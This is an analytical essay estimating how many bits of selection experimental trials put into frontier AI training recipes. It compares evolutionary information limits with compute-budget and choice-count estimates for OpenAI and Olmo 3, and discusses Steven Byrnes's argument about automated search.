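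Without selection, the version would have taken over with probability $p_0$, so selection has supplied $\log_2(1/p_0)$ bits, which equals the total load divided by $\ln 2$. Kimura's load of 0.199 gives 0.29 bits per generation (the match with the figure for a one-in-20 idea is a coincidence). At about one generation a year, 500 million years of evolution would supply about $10^8$ bits, which is Kimura's estimate of the total since the start of the Cambrian period.

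Later estimates start from the number of offspring. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, also by Yudkowsky, considers parents with 16 children, of whom only two can survive and reproduce if the population stays the same size. Keeping two of the 16 supplies 3 bits of selection, the same amount a laboratory gets by keeping one candidate in eight. He puts the usual figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, divided among all the genes under selection in the population.

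R. P. Worden's 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution* gives a lower rate, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation for any one part of an organism's observable traits. David MacKay's textbook chapter "Why have sex?" (2003) gives a much higher one. His model population gains up to roughly 1 bit per generation if mutation alone supplies the variation. If parents also mix their genes, it can gain on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation, where $G$ is the genome's size in bits, so a genome of a million bits could gain around 1,000.

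The square root comes from the variation that mixing genes produces among offspring. Suppose half of $G$ genes are good, and each child inherits a random assortment. The number of good genes per child varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G}/2$, and keeping the better half of the children raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or $0.4\sqrt{G}$ genes. Selection can act on all the genes at once in this way only if every good gene adds the same amount of fitness whatever the others are, but real genes often work only in combination.

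Experiments on recipes can use the same effect. Suppose a team has 100 possible changes and 1,000 runs, and includes a random half of the changes in each run. Every run gives evidence about every change. If the effects are additive, the error in each estimated effect is less than a fifth of what it would be if the team split the runs among the changes and tested them one at a time. Like MacKay's model, this method fails if the changes interact strongly.

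Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain why the earlier limits differ so much. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of outcomes from what chance alone would produce. If a new gene version starts as a single copy among $N$, chance alone would let it take over with probability $1/N$. When selection raises that probability to $\psi$, it has supplied

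$$D = \psi\log_2(N\psi) + (1-\psi)\log_2\frac{N(1-\psi)}{N-1}$$

bits. For $\psi = 1$ this is $\log_2 N$, the same as choosing the best of $N$ candidates. The formula is also useful for unreliable trials. If a laboratory picks the right one of 1,000 candidates only half the time, and otherwise picks any of the others at random, its choice supplies 4 bits instead of 10.

They then prove a general limit on the gain per generation,

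$$\Delta D \le k N C, \qquad C = \sum_g x_g w_g \log_2 w_g .$$

$x_g$ is the share of the population with genetic make-up $g$, and $w_g$ is its fitness relative to the average. $C$ measures how unequal the individuals' chances of reproducing are, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. When selection is weak, each unit of $C$ can supply up to $N$ bits. When selection is so strong that a new version takes over in one generation, each unit supplies only one bit, because most of the selection goes into making the version spread quickly. Kimura's and Worden's limits were too strict because they assumed populations in which chance plays no part.

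| Estimate | Bits per generation | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | One gene version replaces another; load of 0.199 |
| Worden | A small fraction of 1 | One part of an organism's traits; sexual reproduction included |
| Yudkowsky, mammals | About 1 | Selection divided among the genes of the whole population |
| MacKay, mutation alone | Up to about 1 | Fitness effects add up |
| MacKay, mixed genes | On the order of $\sqrt{G}$ | Fitness effects add up |
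| Hledík and colleagues, example | Up to 600 | Population of 10,000; sexual reproduction; very weak selection on each gene |

The 600 in the last row comes from $k = 2$, $N = 10{,}000$ and $C = 0.03$. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably stronger and therefore less efficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

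In plant breeding or computer programs that imitate evolution, they add, the resource that matters may be the number of individuals, which in a program means the number of times it measures fitness. This number is close to a count of trials, and the limit on information grows in proportion to it. They also note that selecting too strongly brings faster gains at first but smaller ones in the long run, because the population loses variation it would need later. A laboratory that keeps only the winner of each round runs the same risk, although it can return to its old code and try a rejected change again.

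## What total does this give for a current frontier model?

The recipe of a current frontier model probably contains between a few hundred and a few thousand bits of selection from trial results. Two separate estimates support that range. One divides a company's computing budget by the size of a typical trial, and the other adds up the choices in a published recipe. Both are illustrations, because they mix measured figures with assumptions that nobody outside the companies can check.

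### From the computing budget

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including roughly $0.5 billion on final training runs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the other $4.5 billion would buy 2.25 billion GPU-hours. Moshi's logged runs averaged about 800 GPU-hours, so that is enough for about 2.8 million runs of that size.

OpenAI's models are much larger than Moshi, and its experiments probably are too, so the table includes runs 100 and 1,000 times larger. The "one pool" column treats all the runs as candidates for a single choice. The last column treats each run as a test of a separate change, which supplies about 0.29 bits assuming one change in 20 works.

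| Average run | Cost per run | Runs in the year | Runs per day | Bits, one pool | Bits, accept-or-reject tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 GPU-hours (Moshi's average) | $1,600 | 2.8 million | 7,700 | 21 | about 800,000 |
| 80,000 GPU-hours | $160,000 | 28,000 | 77 | 15 | about 8,000 |
| 800,000 GPU-hours | $1.6 million | 2,800 | 8 | 11 | about 800 |

The size of the average run and the number of separate decisions account for nearly all of the range, and prices matter much less. If a GPU-hour cost $1.50 to $3 and the total budget was $4 billion to $6 billion, the experiments used 1.2 to 3.7 billion GPU-hours, a threefold range. The success rate of one in 20 is an assumption, but changing it to 3% or 10%, roughly the range for the AI agents described earlier, gives 0.19 to 0.47 bits per test.

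López-Rauhut and colleagues warn that their figures can't be applied directly to other projects, and OpenAI's average run was almost certainly larger than Moshi's. Their percentages imply that the final pre-training run of Moshi's main model took about 44,500 GPU-hours, so the average run was 1.8% as large. If OpenAI's average run were the same fraction of GPT-4.5's estimated 185 million GPU-hours, it would take 3.3 million, and the 2024 budget would pay for only about 680 such runs.

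Olmo 3 suggests smaller trials. The largest small-scale test that Ettinger and colleagues describe trained a model of 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Measured by weights times tokens, that is about 1/1,760 of the final pre-training run of the 32-billion-weight model. The same fraction of GPT-4.5's final run is about 105,000 GPU-hours, which gives about 21,000 runs in the year. This is close to the table's count of 28,000, which seems the most reasonable of the three.

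The 800,000 bits at the top are unrealistic because, if one test in 20 succeeded, 2.8 million tests would have given OpenAI about 140,000 improvements to adopt in a single year, or more than 380 a day.

Even the lower figures need reducing, because only part of the money paid for real trials. If design and tuning took three quarters of it, as in the Moshi project, the estimate falls from 28,000 runs to 21,000. Several runs may also test the same idea, either at different settings within one team or in different teams. The Olmo 3 team made 80 short runs to judge 25 sources of mathematics data, or just over three per source. At five runs per decision, which allows for overlap between teams, 21,000 runs amount to about 4,200 decisions.

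Then there is noise. Suppose a test catches four in five of the changes that really help and wrongly accepts one in 20 of those that don't. The team accepts 8.75% of all changes, and more than half of the accepted ones do nothing. The information that a decision gives about whether a change really helps is

$$h(0.0875) - 0.05\,h(0.8) - 0.95\,h(0.05) \approx 0.428 - 0.036 - 0.272 = 0.12 \text{ bits},$$

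where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no result. The 4,200 decisions therefore supply about 500 bits instead of 8,000. The same deductions turn 800,000 into about 50,000 and 800 into about 50.

OpenAI also spread those bits over every model it worked on that year, from GPT-4.5 to a video generator, so each recipe received only some of them. But budgets have grown since then. At the rate Anthropic's prospectus implies for the first half of 2026, a full year of research and development compute would cost about 2.4 times OpenAI's 2024 figure, though part of that pays for Anthropic's own use of Claude. If the cost of each trial has grown as fast as budgets, the number of trials has stayed the same.

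### From the choices in a published recipe

The other estimate doesn't need a count of runs. If a recipe consists of separate choices and choice $i$ had $n_i$ plausible options, then trials cannot have put more than

$$\sum_i \log_2 n_i$$

bits into it. Olmo 3 is a good recipe to try this on, because Ettinger and colleagues describe not only what they chose but many of the alternatives.

Most of the choices they describe are about data. They sorted web pages and academic papers into the same 24 topics, then decided how much of each topic, source and programming language to use in pre-training. To find good proportions for one set of data types, they trained about five times as many tiny models as there were types. Each had 30 million weights and was trained on 3 billion tokens in a random mixture. They fitted a formula to the results to predict the score of any other mixture, then searched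 for the mixture with the best predicted score that didn't repeat scarce data too often. They did this in three rounds, first for web topics and sources, then for programming languages, then for the topics of academic papers, keeping the proportions from earlier rounds fixed.

The team tests mid-training data with light experiments it calls *microanneals*. A standard microanneal continues training on 5 billion tokens from the new source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and the team compares the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The team kept five of the 25 mathematics sources. It also tested whole mixtures in five rounds, using 100 billion tokens for each test.

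The table gives the number of options for each group of choices. The last two rows are guesses, because the published description covers those choices less fully or the team inherited many of them. The other rows use the counts in the published recipe, except for three assumptions: ten levels for each proportion, 15 programming languages, and 80 candidates for the remaining mid-training sources.

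| Part of the recipe | Choices | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions of topics, sources and programming languages in pre-training | 65 | 10 each | 216 |
| Proportions of the 24 sources in mid-training | 23 | 10 each | 76 |
| Mathematics sources to keep | 5 out of 25 | 53,130 combinations | 16 |
| Other mid-training sources to keep | 16 out of about 80 | about $3\times10^{16}$ combinations | 55 |
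| Smaller tests of data formats and long documents | 10 | 2 to 10 each | 18 |
| Architecture and optimizer settings | 40 | 10 each | 133 |
| Post-training settings and data | 60 | 10 each | 199 |
| Total | | | 713 |

The smaller tests include nine ways of rewriting one mathematics dataset and six ways of adapting how the model represents word position so that it can handle longer documents. Each group has one fewer proportion to choose than it has data types, because the proportions must add up to 100%.

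The total depends heavily on how finely a team could have set each value. With three levels instead of ten for every proportion and setting, it falls to about 390 bits, and with 100 levels it rises to about 1,340. Ten levels may be too many for the data mixture, because the three rounds of tiny models probably came to around 350 runs, which is not enough to fix 65 proportions precisely.

The list also leaves out changes that the team tested and rejected without describing them. If one change in 20 works, each rejection supplies only about 0.07 bits, so a thousand unrecorded rejections would add about 74 bits. The list would also miss any details of the recipe's code that the team settled by trial.

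These 713 bits are an upper limit, and trials probably supplied far fewer, because many of the settings came from OLMo 2 and the team sometimes chose an option that had scored worse. In a microanneal, SwallowCode, a dataset of rewritten Python code, raised the score on a coding test by 10.3 points, while the team's own imitation raised it by 5.0. The team used the imitation because it had a permissive licence.

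Other choices depended on the team's priorities, which no trial could determine, such as how much mathematical ability to give up for better general knowledge. One trial mixture left out question-and-answer data in favour of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. It scored higher than the final mixture on mathematics (60.8 against 57.3) but lower on multiple-choice questions outside science (69.6 against 77.4).

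### Comparing the two estimates

Olmo 3 is the only project here where both methods apply. If we count its development compute as 8,600 runs of Moshi's average size, and each run as a separate accept-or-reject test, we get about 2,500 bits, more than three times the maximum that the recipe's choices can contain. After deductions for overlap, noise and other uses of compute, the trial method gives about 150 bits, well below that maximum.

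The tiny models used for the data mixture show another weakness of dividing a budget by the size of a run. The final pre-training run of the 32-billion-weight model was about two million times larger than each of them, measured by weights times tokens. Roughly 350 such runs used less than 0.02% as much compute as the final run, yet they helped settle proportions that contain up to 216 bits, nearly a third of the total. A company can get a large part of its selection bits from runs that use very little of its budget, as long as small models rank the options correctly.

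A frontier recipe probably contains more choices than Olmo 3's, because its makers also have to decide how to train on images and sound, how to teach the model to use software, and how to mix many kinds of practice tasks in reinforcement learning. With three times as many choices, the ceiling is about 2,100 bits, and with ten times as many it is about 7,100. Reaching 50,000 bits would take about 15,000 ten-way choices, and it is hard to see how a single recipe could contain so many unless a program tested and chose thousands of individual datasets or practice tasks. The range of a few hundred to a few thousand bits comes from the 500-bit trial estimate, the ceilings for larger recipes, and the likelihood that trials settled only some of the choices.

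### Data filters

The recipe estimate doesn't count decisions about individual documents. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering with simple rules and removing duplicates left about 9.7 billion, and the final mixture used 3.15 billion of those. Recording which of the 9.7 billion were used would take about 8.8 billion bits, more than 12 million times the 713 bits in the recipe estimate.

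Hardly any of those bits came from trials. The team trained a small classifier to recognise good text, using chat and question-and-answer data as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones. Anyone with the classifier, the documents and the sampling rules could reproduce the list. The classifier's information came from its training examples, much as the information in a language model's weights comes from its training text.

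The team chose the filter's settings through trials. For one collection of science-heavy pages, it used microanneals to choose a minimum score of 0.6, which kept the top 2.83%. If there were ten plausible cut-offs, that choice supplied at most 3.3 bits, even though it determined whether each page in the collection was kept.

A recipe can also appear to have more free choices than it does. The team divided its web text into 480 groups, by topic and by 20 levels of quality, and each group had its own repetition rate. Counting each rate as a free choice among ten options would add about 1,600 bits. Most of those bits would be counted twice, because the team calculated the rates from the topic proportions, the total number of tokens and a limit of seven repeats.

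The same reasoning applies to synthetic data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of Olmo 3's step-by-step reasoning examples, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote web pages about math. These texts carry information from the training of other companies' models. The team used microanneals only to choose which texts to include and in what quantity.

### A line of models and the whole field

Earlier generations add bits only where later choices are new. If $R_1,\dots,R_n$ are the recipes of successive generations and $K$ is what the laboratory knew without its trials, the total information in all of them is

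$$H(R_1,\dots,R_n \mid K) = \sum_{g=1}^{n} H(R_g \mid R_1,\dots,R_{g-1},K).$$

Each term measures what someone who knew the earlier recipes could not have predicted, so a setting that a team copies unchanged adds nothing, however many trials it originally took to choose.

Narrowing a choice adds bits. Suppose one team chose a learning rate from six powers of ten, and a later team chose one of ten values near the winner. Together they supplied $\log_2 6 + \log_2 10 = \log_2 60$, or about 5.9 bits. A third team that tests the same ten values and confirms the answer adds no bits to the recipe, though it makes the choice more certain.

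In an invented example, a laboratory's first recipe contains 700 bits of selection, and each new base model reopens a third of its choices. After the six to nine steps estimated for OpenAI, the whole line would have used between 2,100 and 2,800 bits. That total measures how much selecting the laboratory has done. The newest recipe still contains only 700 bits, because later decisions replaced many of the earlier ones.

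Adding up the companies' bits overstates the total for the whole field even more. If ten companies make the same 4,200 noisy decisions, each gets about 500 bits, for a sum of 5,000. But perfect answers to all 4,200 questions would supply only about 1,200 bits at a success rate of one in 20, so the ten companies together learn at most 2.4 times as much as one. They would have to share their results to reach that limit.

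If ten companies had each worked for ten years at OpenAI's 2024 pace of 500 bits per year, and none had repeated another's tests, they would have supplied 50,000 bits. This is a rough upper figure for the field, and a generous one, because budgets were much smaller in most of those years. If nine tests in ten were repeats, the total would be about 5,000 bits. Kimura's $10^8$ bits for evolution since the Cambrian is 2,000 times the higher figure.

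The total for the whole field can be larger than the total for any one recipe, because it includes choices between designs that the recipe's developer never considered, such as those for image models, and evidence against ideas that nobody now uses.

### Byrnes and his critics

The comments on Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* include an argument about how many bits an automated search can supply. Byrnes accepts that searches over settings will help build AGI, but he doesn't accept that a search will do most of the design.

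He argues that automated design suits programs that take little compute to run and are extremely complicated. A search can run an image classifier millions of times, for example, and nobody could write down by hand everything that makes a picture look like a truck. By contrast, a single test of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the algorithm works by fairly simple principles that people can discover for themselves. He points out that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms.

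One commenter called the post "strawmanish" and listed research it had ignored, including AutoML-Zero, which evolves learning programs out of basic mathematical operations, and population-based training. This second method trains many models in parallel and repeatedly replaces the weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones. DeepMind used it to train the competing agents behind AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. The commenter also asked about a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects an earlier prediction using a later one.

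Byrnes replied that the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues had chosen only the loss function, which is one part of a large human-written program. By his count, that function contained at most 104 bits. The researchers had deliberately made the set of possible functions wide enough to include known methods, so unsurprisingly the search found one. They could also read the result and explain why it was sensible. He estimated that the rest of the program would take many thousands of lines of code, all based on existing knowledge of reinforcement learning.

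His 104 bits, like the 713 for Olmo 3, come from the size of the set of options rather than the number of trials. They correspond to about $2\times10^{31}$ possible choices, far too many for any search to score individually, so the search must have worked in steps. The human-written part is probably much larger. If the code had 5,000 lines, and each contained only ten bits that an expert could not have guessed, the total would be 50,000 bits, nearly 500 times as many as in the loss function.

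Population-based training is a better objection to Byrnes's view that outer searches are slow. In a hypothetical example, a program trains 16 models at once and replaces the worse eight every hour with altered copies of the better eight. Each round decides whether a surviving line of models keeps its latest alteration, which supplies at most about one bit, so 1,000 rounds could supply up to about 1,000 bits in six weeks. However, those bits can only affect what the program is allowed to alter. If it varies ten settings, most later decisions reverse or refine earlier ones, and the program still has the design that people gave it.

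Other commenters objected on different grounds. GPT-3 can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, and nobody wrote the procedure it uses to do this. One commenter therefore said Byrnes seemed to be defining a learning algorithm as one that humans understand, which would make it unsurprising that humans had designed them all. Another thought that reinforcement learning shapes a network's high-level structure roughly as evolution shaped the brain.

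Byrnes agreed that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but doubted that this would be enough for AGI. He guessed that specifying how the regions of a brain-like network connect would take "hundreds or low thousands but not millions of bits", and expected these to come partly from automated search and partly from neuroscience and human guesswork. He was describing a different kind of system, but the estimates for frontier recipes fall in the same range.

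If a few hundred to a few thousand bits is right, Byrnes's claim holds for the research loop. Researchers use trials to choose among options that people mostly thought of beforehand, and the choices are few enough to list. The totals exclude human reasoning, such as choosing a transformer, writing the code and judging which ideas deserve a test, so they understate the human share of the design.

The count is not a reply to the commenters who pointed to GPT-3, because the abilities they had in mind come from gradient descent. The 32 billion weights of Olmo 3 take about 500 billion bits to store at the precision used in training. The model may have learned much less than that, but its weights can hold vastly more information than trials put into the recipe. One commenter conceded that full automation seemed to need more computing after weak progress in having machines discover learning algorithms.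 The commenter estimated $10^{33}$ operations instead of $10^{28}$, or about 15 million times Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 instead of 150 times.

Olmo 3 also shows that people can deliberately encourage abilities of this kind. Its team chose seven reasoning skills from published research, including backtracking and checking one's own work, and had other models write examples of them. Adding these examples to a strong mixture of mathematics and code raised one mathematics score by about 14 points. This trial confirmed that the examples helped, and gradient descent produced whatever procedure the model now uses. The trial could have contributed as little as one bit of selection, for the decision to keep the data.
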